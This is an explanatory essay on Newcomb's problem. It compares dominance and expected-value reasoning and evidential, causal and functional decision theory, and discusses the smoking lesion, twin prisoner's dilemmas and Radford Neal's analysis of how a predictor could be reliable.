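# Newcomb's problem and the dependence between an agent's choice and a predictor's forecast

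## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do two good arguments conflict?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A predictor forecasts which of two acts an agent will perform and sets up the agent's rewards based on that forecast before the agent acts. The agent therefore cannot change the forecast, but the forecast is nearly always right. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether this accuracy gives the agent a reason to choose one act over the other.

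The agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B, which is known as one-boxing, or take both boxes, which is known as two-boxing. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it puts the million in box B; if it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves box B empty. Then it departs, and the contents stay as they are. The agent knows all this, and knows too that the predictor has a good record. There are four possible outcomes:

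| | Forecast of one-boxing (box B full) | Forecast of two-boxing (box B empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) lists several conditions that usually go unstated: the agent plays only once, has ample time to think after the predictor has filled box B or left it empty, cares only about the money, and values every extra dollar equally. Nozick added that the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide.

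William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and in 1969 published the first article on it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner introduced it to a wider public in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973, and his follow-up, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), included Nozick's comments on readers' letters. In that article, Nozick gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy, writing only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in it.

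### The argument from expected value

A figure helps, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use 99%. Suppose that the predictor is right that often about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. An agent who one-boxes then has a 99% chance of finding the million and a 1% chance of finding nothing. An agent who two-boxes will find box B empty 99 times in 100 and leave with $1,000; once in 100 the predictor will have slipped, and the agent collects $1,001,000. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding gives the expected value of each act:

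- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing comes out ahead by $979,000.

The conclusion does not need anything like 99%. Write *r* for the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*r*. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *r*), because the two-boxer gets the thousand for certain and the million only when the predictor errs. The two acts tie when

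1,000,000*r* = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *r*)

2,000,000*r* = 1,001,000

*r* = 0.5005.

A predictor who tossed a coin would have an accuracy of 0.5. Five more correct forecasts in ten thousand would make the expected payoffs of the two acts equal, and any higher accuracy favors one-boxing. The threshold is this low because the prizes are so unequal. A one-boxer gives up a certain $1,000, but the probability that box B is full is *r* for a one-boxer and 1 − *r* for a two-boxer, a difference of 2*r* − 1. With a million dollars in question, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point offsets the lost $1,000. A smaller ratio between the prizes raises the threshold, but not by much. Neal notes that if box B might hold only ten times what box A holds, an accuracy above 0.55 is enough to favor one-boxing.

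| Accuracy *r* | Expected value of one-boxing | Expected value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and thought the puzzle had force only when the predictor was almost sure to be right. Neal thinks he misjudged people, and points out that several later writers, including Arif Ahmed and Frank Arntzenius, use a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If Nozick was right about people's reactions, those reactions need explaining. At 0.6 the calculation favours one-boxing by $199,000, so anyone who values money as the problem stipulates and still takes both boxes is already disregarding the calculation, and it is unclear why the same person should follow it at 0.99.

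### The argument from dominance

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that box B either contains the million or is empty before the agent chooses. If it contains the million, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking box B alone, so the argument does not depend on the predictor's record. One act *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and according to a very plausible principle, a rational agent never picks a dominated act.

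Nozick reinforced this argument by imagining that the far side of box B is transparent and that someone has been looking into it for a week, so this onlooker knows whether the million is there. The onlooker's presence seems unlikely to change what the agent ought to do, and an onlooker who wished the agent well would hope the agent takes both boxes, whatever box B contained.

Many of the letters to *Scientific American* treated this argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. That misreads it, as Nozick replied. Two-boxers fully expect to find box B empty and to go home with $1,000. They hold that, with box B empty, one-boxing would have brought them nothing at all. (That one-boxers typically end up richer is common ground; what it proves is not.)

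Some philosophers think the dominance argument fails, at least when the predictor is infallible, since the agent then seems to be choosing between a sure million and a sure thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* rejects this, following Howard Sobel, on the grounds that a one-boxer who is certain of receiving the million would still have received a thousand more by taking both boxes. The reply is consistent, but it relies on a conditional about a case in which an infallible predictor is wrong. Much of the later literature is about how to understand such conditionals.

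### When is it safe to reason by dominance?

Dominance reasoning sometimes goes wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student about to sit an exam might argue that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she should not study. Her argument fails because studying makes passing more likely. Comparing acts state by state doesn't work when the acts help determine the state.

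The dominance principle also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the two states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", two-boxing yields $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act dominates. The principle therefore needs a condition that specifies which states it properly applies to, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about that condition.

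One candidate rule allows an agent to reason by dominance if each state has the same probability whichever act the agent performs. Otherwise, the agent should compute expected values, using the probability of each state given each act. This rule gives the right answer in the student's case, and it favours one-boxing, because a full box B is far more probable given one-boxing than two-boxing. Nozick proposed the rule in his original article but then gave it up because of examples like the following.

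Nozick imagined a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, whoever inherits the gene also inherits a leaning towards scholarly life. The man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father, and so that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the man's choice may change what he and others believe about who his father was but cannot change the fact. He concluded that dominance fails only when the acts influence the states, as studying influences passing, and not when they are merely evidence about the states, so he took both boxes.

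### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers later developed these two conditions into general theories. Both theories rank acts by a weighted average of how good the outcomes are, and differ only in the weights.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says: choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. For an act *a* and possible states *s*,

EDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*).

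Here u(*a*, *s*) is the value to the agent of doing *a* when the state is *s*, and P(*s* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of *s*, supposing the agent learns that she does *a*. The sign Σ means that the products for all the states are added together. The 99% calculation used this formula.

Causal decision theory (CDT) says: choose the act whose causal effects you expect to be best. Robert Stalnaker proposed one way of writing it in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978:

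CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*a* > *s*) × u(*a*, *s*).

The expression *a* > *s* stands for the conditional "if the agent were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain". In Newcomb's problem the agent's act has no influence on box B, so the probability that the box would be full if she one-boxed, or if she two-boxed, is just the probability *p* that it is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, which is the dominance argument again. Lewis's own version, published in 1981, does not use these conditionals. It averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act, weighting each hypothesis by its probability before the agent takes the act into account. It gives the same result here.

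If every correlation between act and state exists because the act brings the state about, then P(*s* | *a*) equals P(*a* > *s*) and the two theories' sums are identical. This holds for the student and for most everyday choices. The weights differ when a state correlates with the act for some other reason, but the theories recommend different acts only if that remaining correlation is strong enough. With a predictor of accuracy 0.5003, for example, box B is slightly more likely to be full given one-boxing, but followers of both theories will still take both boxes.

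### A causal graph for the problem

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theorists usually understand it, has two chains that start from the same place:

disposition → forecast → contents of box B → payoff

disposition → act → payoff

"Disposition" means whatever features of the agent, when the predictor examines her, both influence her later act and give the predictor a basis for the forecast. No arrow leads from the act to the forecast or to box B. The act and the contents of box B are still correlated because the disposition is a common cause of both.

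The question "what if the agent one-boxes?" can be read in two ways on the graph. The first is to *condition* on the act, which means treating it as something learned and revising all other beliefs to fit. One-boxing is a sign of a one-boxing disposition, that disposition makes a forecast of one-boxing likely, and the forecast puts the million in the box. The second is to *set* the act, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(act = one-boxing). Setting a variable means erasing every arrow that points into it, giving it the chosen value, and working out the consequences along the remaining arrows. With the arrow from disposition to act gone, the act is no longer evidence about the disposition, so the forecast and the contents of box B keep their earlier probabilities.

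Suppose that half of all participants one-box, that the predictor's accuracy is 99%, and that the agent regards herself as typical. Before deciding, she gives box B a probability of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 of being full. Conditioning on one-boxing raises this to 0.99, and conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 0.01. Setting the act to either value leaves it at 0.5. If she follows EDT, she uses the conditional probabilities and expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. If she follows CDT, she uses 0.5 for both acts, so she expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing.

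### The smoking lesion

The same graph describes a case in which most people agree with CDT. The philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced it in 1980, and Yudkowsky and Soares supply numbers that match Newcomb's. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

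She can condition on her act. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker then escapes cancer with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, and a non-smoker with probability 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.892. The EDT value of smoking is $108,000 + $1,000 = $109,000, and the value of abstaining is $892,000, so EDT favours abstaining. Again, a very weak correlation would be enough, because abstaining has the higher value once the lesion is more common among smokers by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

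Abstaining looks like a mistake to most people, because it does not remove a lesion and the agent gives up something she enjoys only to avoid bad news. If she calculates by setting the act instead of conditioning on it, her chance of cancer is the same either way, and smoking is worth $1,000 more. Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence, due to Ellery Eells. An agent can notice her own craving for cigarettes, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an evidential theory amended in this way also recommends two-boxing, so it does not help anyone who favoured EDT because it wins the million.

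Two-boxers argue that refraining from smoking in the lesion case is irrational, that Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure, and that one-boxing is therefore irrational too. It is unclear how much this proves. Nozick warned that a clear case does not settle a hard one just by resembling it, since whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel therefore needs to explain why Newcomb's problem seems less clear without giving a reason to choose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is such a reason, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. Their functional decision theory (FDT) therefore favours both one-boxing and smoking.

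### Two prisoners who think alike

Lewis argued in "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" (1979) that Newcomb's problem, despite its exotic-seeming predictor, is already present in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Suppose also that the two are psychological twins who know they weigh the same considerations in the same way.

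| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis explained why this is not a coincidence. Each prisoner can in effect take $1,000 by defecting or leave it by cooperating. She may also receive $1 million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. She receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem receives it if and only if the predictor forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000. Lewis pointed out that the forecast need not come before the choice or be intended as a forecast. Any process can serve if its outcome is good evidence of what the agent does, and the choice of a psychological twin in the same predicament is such evidence.

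CDT and EDT again disagree. A prisoner who follows CDT defects, because defecting dominates cooperating. A prisoner who follows EDT cooperates, because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. Two prisoners who follow CDT leave with $1,000 each, while two who follow EDT leave with $1,000,000 each.

In a 2013 article, José Luis Bermúdez denied that the equivalence holds. He argued that a player who is sure her twin will do as she does no longer regards the two outcomes in which they choose differently as possible, and that a game with only two possible outcomes is not a prisoner's dilemma. This is a fair point about perfect twins, but it is much weaker for imperfect ones, for whom all four outcomes remain possible. The expected-value argument for cooperating works whenever the probability that the prisoners' choices match is above 0.5005. At a probability of only 0.51,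 that argument therefore still works, and the dominance argument for defecting is unaffected.

### How philosophers divide

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem" (quoted in Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*). He favored taking two boxes, and Newcomb favored taking one. Readers of *Scientific American* were less evenly split. According to Gardner's column, of the first 148 who wrote in with a solution, 89 were for one-boxing, 37 were for two-boxing, five proposed some way of cheating, and 17 thought the set-up impossible or incoherent. These readers chose to write in, so they were not a random sample.

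Professional philosophers lean the other way. According to the *Survey Results* of the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents who gave a view on the problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and another 31% gave some other answer. A further 714, or 40% of everyone who took the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The 48 respondents who work on decision theory were much less divided, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one.

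## How could a predictor be reliable, and what does its reliability tell the agent?

The expected-value argument for one-boxing assumes that the predictor is accurate without explaining how. The method matters because two predictors with the same percentage of correct forecasts can give an agent very different grounds for expecting a full box if she one-boxes.

### Four ways to forecast a choice

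A simulating predictor runs or represents the agent's own process of deciding and forecasts whatever that process yields. It needs a detailed picture of her brain and of the room in which she will think, because small accidents can change a decision. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, mentions a memory that happens to surface and a pencil lead that breaks in the middle of a calculation. Classical physics would allow measurements as fine as one liked. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy that leaves the original undisturbed, so a simulation of a person could be accurate only if her thinking depends on coarser features of the brain. Nobody knows whether it does. (The obstacle is peculiar to brains: a program on a digital computer is easy to copy exactly.)

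A predictor might instead judge character or intentions, as an employer does in an interview. It knows what the agent has said, how she behaves and perhaps how she talks about the boxes. It errs when she hides her intentions, or when she sincerely intends one thing and later thinks of an argument for the other. The philosopher Peter Slezak suggested detecting the decision itself in the brain's electrical activity, where it appears some 350 to 400 milliseconds before the agent is aware of it. But in Newcomb's problem she has ample time to think after the predictor has filled box B or left it empty, and Neal dismisses a gap of under half a second as ridiculous.

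If the agent reasons well, a predictor may only need to know her beliefs to forecast her choice. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) analyses a game in which the predictor knows the agent's beliefs and payoffs, works out which act has the higher expected payoff for her, and forecasts that act. Such a predictor would make wrong forecasts about anyone who miscalculates.

A trait-based predictor uses a fact about the agent, such as her nationality or a gene, and figures on how often people with that trait one-box. It can be wrong about people who are unusual for their group, and about whole groups whose habits have changed since it collected the figures.

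A record-based predictor forecasts the agent's choice from her choices in earlier games. It errs when she has changed her mind since, or when the earlier games differed from this one in a way that matters to her. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky pretended to have such a predictor in a 1992 experiment, which Neal describes. Their 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and forecast their choice in a Newcomb problem. Supposedly, 92% of earlier participants who took only box B had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. There was no program, but 65% of the participants one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the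 one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Those figures are probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. The stakes were only about a dollar, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people would choose with a million at stake.

### What "right 99% of the time" can mean

Suppose 10,000 people play, and 9,900 of them two-box. A lazy predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone without examining anyone. A skilled predictor examines each player and is right about 99% of the one-boxers and 99% of the two-boxers. Both predictors are 99% accurate overall.

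| Share of correct forecasts | Lazy predictor | Skilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Among all players | 99% | 99% |
| Among players who one-box | 0% | 99% |
| Among players who two-box | 100% | 99% |
| Among forecasts of one-boxing | no such forecasts | 50% |
| Among forecasts of two-boxing | 99% | 99.99% |

The lazy predictor never puts the million in box B, so all 100 one-boxers leave with nothing and each of the 9,900 two-boxers leaves with $1,000. A player who heard "99%" and expected $990,000 from one-boxing would get nothing, when taking both boxes would have paid $1,000. This is why high overall accuracy does not settle what EDT recommends, as the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975. Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem was that the predictor must work this way. He thought it obvious that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast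 two-boxing every time and be right about 90% of the time.

An agent who is deciding can suppose that she one-boxes or that she two-boxes, but she does not know the forecast. The figures she needs are therefore the accuracy among one-boxers, *r*₁, and the accuracy among two-boxers, *r*₂. One-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000*r*₁, and two-boxing has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *r*₂). One-boxing comes out ahead when

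*r*₁ + *r*₂ > 1.001.

The sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ is 1.98 for the skilled predictor but exactly 1 for the lazy one, so even a follower of EDT takes both boxes when facing the lazy predictor. EDT can recommend one-boxing even when the two accuracies differ and one is below one half. Neal considers a predictor with *r*₁ = 0.2 and *r*₂ = 0.9. One-boxing then has an expected value of $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000, but a one-boxer has an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether people who say they follow EDT would really one-box in this case.

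Accuracy given the forecast matters to an onlooker who can see into box B, rather than to the player. The skilled predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing for 99 of the 100 one-boxers and wrongly forecasts it for 99 of the 9,900 two-boxers. An onlooker who sees a full box should therefore give the player only a 50% chance of one-boxing.

Even the right pair of figures can be wrong for a particular player, because they are averages over all players. Suppose that every player decides by a random device, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell which group a player is in but cannot forecast the device's outcome. If it predicts each group's more likely act, it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a player who has chosen to one-box with probability 0.8 can infer that box B is full whatever the device's outcome.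 For her, *r*₁ is 1 and *r*₂ is 0, so the sum is again 1.

A 2019 story by Viger, Hefer and Viger illustrates the same point, apparently unintentionally. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds box B empty, to the amusement of those who favour one-boxing. But she knew what Cassandra had asked and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. Neal observes that she could work out before choosing that box B was empty, so one-boxing would have given her no reason to expect a million.

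### Mackie's doubt and Neal's answer to it

These cases raise the question of whether a well-informed agent could reasonably hold the probabilities that the problem assigns her. J. L. Mackie claimed in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything that the problem, naturally understood, requires. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez thought Mackie might not have covered every possibility, but he challenged others to describe a case fully and explain convincingly how a rational agent could come to have the required conditional probabilities. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has also called the problem science fiction.

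Neal describes a trait-based predictor that needs no future technology. Each participant first enters an examination room, where the predictor may measure her height or brain volume and look up her history. The predictor then fills box B or leaves it empty, and the participant goes to a second room to decide, with pencil, paper and plenty of time. Neal sets two conditions on accuracy. An outside observer must find the predictor equally accurate among one-boxers and two-boxers. Nothing the participant knows, including her private thoughts while deliberating, should change her probability that the forecast is right given her act.

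The predictor is accurate because it sorts people into narrow groups. One group might contain everyone who was born in North America, has never taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no attributes make 16 groups. An attribute can help even if it does not influence the choice. Height, for example, is evidence of sex, which might influence the choice. Since groups of people differ on average in almost everything, it would be a strange coincidence if they all one-boxed equally often.

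His simplest example has 1,000 participants in two groups. Group 1 has 800, of whom 5% one-box, and group 2 has 200, of whom 55% one-box.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 40 | 760 |
| **Group 2** | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each group, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To make the two rates equal, it must make some forecasts at random. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group 2 and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of group 1, it is correct for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. That is far below 99% but far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

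People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money, so to find out how often each group one-boxes, the predictor has to run trial games. In these it falsely claims an accuracy that it does not yet have, perhaps bribing witnesses to vouch for it. If the choices it observes would allow that accuracy, it can begin the real games. Otherwise, it repeats the trials on new people with a lower claim. The predictor can also handle a large number of groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million groups, but a statistical model that allows attributes to interact only in pairs has 231 quantities to estimate instead of about two million.

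### What a participant should believe about the accuracy

A participant's beliefs about box B should depend on whether she knows her group. If she knows that she is in group 2 and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone there, she knows that the box is full and learns nothing more about it from her choice. If she does not know her group, which is plausible when the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants, her choice is evidence about what the box contains. If she one-boxes, she learns that she is one of the 150 one-boxers, 110 of whom are in group 2, and her probability that box B is full is 77%. If she two-boxes, she learns that she is probably in group 1, and her probability that box B is empty is also 77%.

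A participant might also know her group but have no idea how often its members one-box. Her own choice is then a sample of one from the group, and evidence that the same choice is common there. Neal works through such cases with a predictor whose overall accuracy is 70%. If the groups are the same size and she has the same prior expectations about each, her probability that the forecast is right is exactly 70% whichever act she chooses. If one group contains 80% of participants, the probability is about 72% for its members and 63% for members of the smaller group.

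Private knowledge is harder to deal with. A participant who had an unusual religious upbringing, or who has just thought of what seems to her a new and clever argument for two-boxing, may doubt that the predictor's figures apply to her. In one calculation, 20% of participants share a characteristic that the predictor does not know about, and their probability that the forecast is right falls from 70% to 56%. The predictor can limit such doubts by keeping its groups secret. Whether it could remove them in practice is an empirical question, and Neal claims only that it is easy to imagine a case where it does, without assuming anything fantastic.

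His second condition is stricter than his argument needs. EDT and CDT disagree when *r*₁ and *r*₂ add up to more than 1.001, so a participant's figures can differ widely from the advertised accuracy without removing the conflict. In the most lopsided case he tabulates, a member of the smaller group should think the forecast 77% likely to be right if she one-boxes and only 29% likely if she two-boxes. These figures badly violate his condition, but they add up to about 1.06, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. Bermúdez's challenge therefore seems to have an answer for moderately accurate predictors, provided that the participant's choice is still evidence about people like her.

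### Why Neal takes two boxes from one predictor and one from another

Neal recommends two-boxing when the forecast is based on data about groups. He argues from a version of the smoking lesion that he alters to block the tickle defence. In it, everybody craves cigarettes equally and knows all the facts, and the lesion works only by inclining people towards a decision rule that tells them to smoke. The agent's cravings therefore don't show whether she has the lesion, and smoking gives her new evidence that she does. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. Ellery Eells had objected that rational people would all use the same rule, with or without the lesion, but decades of disagreement over Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people do not.

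The next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on what most people in the population do. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and they think the two equally likely. A participant who considers herself typical and one-boxes should now give a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

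to a one-boxing majority, and so to a full box. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. The predictor is as indifferent to individuals as the lazy one who always forecasts two-boxing, and the only difference is that participants do not know which forecast it has made. Since all of them find the same thing in box B, the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and Neal hopes that this makes two-boxing look obviously right.

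He then returns to individual forecasts with the story of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. Any of these differences might affect how people choose, and the predictor may rely on church membership lists, library loans or restaurant bills. He argues that a participant who knew exactly how these causes linked her choice to the forecast would take both boxes, however the causes worked, so she should take both boxes even without knowing. John Pollock had argued similarly that, if the predictor uses a single gene, an agent who would two-box whatever a genetic test showed should two-box without paying $500 for the test.

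Ahmed rejects this step. Before the test, the agent's act is evidence about what is in box B, and afterwards it is not, so she faces a different problem. Anyone who assumes that this difference is irrelevant to her choice is already assuming that EDT is false. Ahmed's reply seems right, although Neal's cases may still make two-boxing more attractive to someone who is undecided. A committed follower of EDT can accept every fact in those cases and still one-box.

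For simulating predictors the recommendation is the reverse. On a functionalist view of the mind, according to which anything that works in the right way has conscious thoughts, a detailed enough simulation of a participant would itself be conscious. An agent who is deliberating would then be unable to tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real participant to get the money in either case. If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. The expected causal benefit of one-boxing is therefore

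0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends one-boxing. EDT agrees. If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, the best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, because the real participant then occasionally picks up the extra $1,000 at almost no risk. The expected gain over always one-boxing is eight cents.

This result depends on assumptions that are not part of Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent does not care about the real one, CDT again recommends two-boxing. If a simulation could be accurate without being conscious, the agent would know that she was real, and Neal would then treat the predictor like one that uses groups. He also allows that uncertainty about being simulated may break the rules of the problem, since the agent is no longer sure that box B was filled or left empty before she chose.

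He also argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect, say 99.99% accurate, only by simulating the agent. If so, the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing with a near-perfect predictor comes from cases in which CDT also recommends one-boxing, and it is no evidence for EDT. The claim about simulation seems too strong for some pools of participants. Philosophers who have published on Newcomb's problem include both one-boxers and two-boxers, and a predictor might do very well just by reading their articles. However, these philosophers would be poor subjects, because any who guessed the method could infer what was in box B from their own publications.

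### How to check a claimed predictor

Writers in the early debate mostly justified trust in the predictor by its past successes. George Schlesinger, who held that free choices are inherently unpredictable, argued in 1974 that no amount of such evidence should raise the agent's confidence. That is hard to accept, because people forecast one another's choices fairly well every day. Still, a run of successes does not show what produced it, and an agent who plays only once cannot learn the predictor's method from her own results.

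Cheating is the most urgent possibility to exclude. In Weber's game, the agent thinks there is some probability *p* that the predictor will see her choice and then change the contents of box B. One-boxing gives her an expected gain of $1,000,000 × *p* and costs her $1,000, so it is the better act on purely causal grounds once *p* exceeds one in a thousand. A long unbroken run of correct forecasts could easily make an agent that suspicious. She should therefore want an independent person to seal box B and keep it in sight until she has chosen. She should also choose for herself which past players to question, since the predictor in Neal's scheme would bribe some of them.

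The agent should next ask how many players fell into each of the four combinations of act and forecast. These counts give *r*₁ and *r*₂ directly, whereas a single percentage cannot distinguish the skilled predictor from the lazy one. She can also ask for separate counts for people like her. Neal suggests asking past participants whether they knew any decision theory, whether the problem puzzled them and whether they nearly changed their minds, then checking that the predictor did equally well in every category.

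Counts, however detailed, cannot show whether the predictor follows the choice or a trait that usually accompanies it, so an experiment is needed. In the altered lesion story, researchers assign people at random to smoke or not to smoke, find no difference in cancer rates, and conclude that smoking is harmless. Experimenters can do the same with the boxes by tossing a coin, after the predictor has finished with box B, to decide whether each player takes one box or two. If players assigned to take one box find the million more often, then either someone is tampering with the boxes or the predictor can forecast the coin. If they do not, the act has no influence on box B. But the experiment cannot distinguish a trait-based predictor from one that simulates the players' reasoning, because the coin bypasses that reasoning.

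To tell whether a predictor relies on a trait such as ancestry or simulates people's reasoning, the experimenters must change how people reason before the predictor examines them, without changing the trait. Suppose 90% of the Norwegians in the town one-box and 90% of the Italians two-box. The experimenters pick half the Italians at random and teach them an argument for one-boxing, after which 80% of that group one-box. A predictor that goes by ancestry still forecasts two-boxing for every Italian, so it is right about 90% of the untaught Italians but only 20% of those taught. A predictor that simulates the players' reasoning forecasts one-boxing for most of the taught Italians and stays accurate. The selection has to be random because Italians who volunteered for the lesson might already have leaned towards one-boxing, and the predictor might have had some other sign of that leaning.

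A good judge of character would probably pass this test too, since people who have just changed their minds tend to show it. To distinguish such a judge from a simulator, the experimenters could pay a random half of the players to pretend during the examination that they intend to one-box. The pretence should fool a predictor that relies on what people say and how they behave, but not an accurate simulator, which would reproduce both the pretence and the choice that follows it.

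## What is subjunctive dependence, and how does it lead to one-boxing?

A predictor that simulates the agent goes through the same reasoning as she does, so the forecast and the choice agree for much the same reason that two people who do the same sum get the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares built a decision theory on this comparison. They hold that a good forecast depends, in a sense, on what the agent is going to choose, even though her choice does not cause it, and they call this relation subjunctive dependence. By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. In the smoking case, whether the agent has the lesion does not depend in this way on whether she smokes.

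A function here is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. For example, addition gives 7336 for the inputs 6288 and 1048. An agent's decision function gives an act for each combination of beliefs, goals and observations. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist apart from the machines and brains that compute them. They refer to the function only to simplify the exposition, and could have said instead that the two systems depend on each other.

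### Calculators, a scribe and the colour pink

Suppose someone enters 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe. A person who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, even though neither calculator influences the other. She can't be certain, because a cosmic ray may have disturbed a circuit or she may have misread the number. In Newcomb's problem, the agent corresponds to one calculator and the predictor's model of her to the other. If the model is slightly wrong, or the agent's decisions are partly random, the connection is weaker but still there.

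Any two calculators on Earth share some history, which might explain causally why they agree. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out this explanation by placing the second calculator on the far side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still agree, now because of a fact about addition rather than a shared past. The example shows that two systems can agree without a common cause, but it shows less about Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has examined the agent and her earlier state helped cause the forecast. A causal decision theorist can accept the example and still say that, in Newcomb's problem, this earlier state is a common cause that fully explains why the choice and the forecast match.

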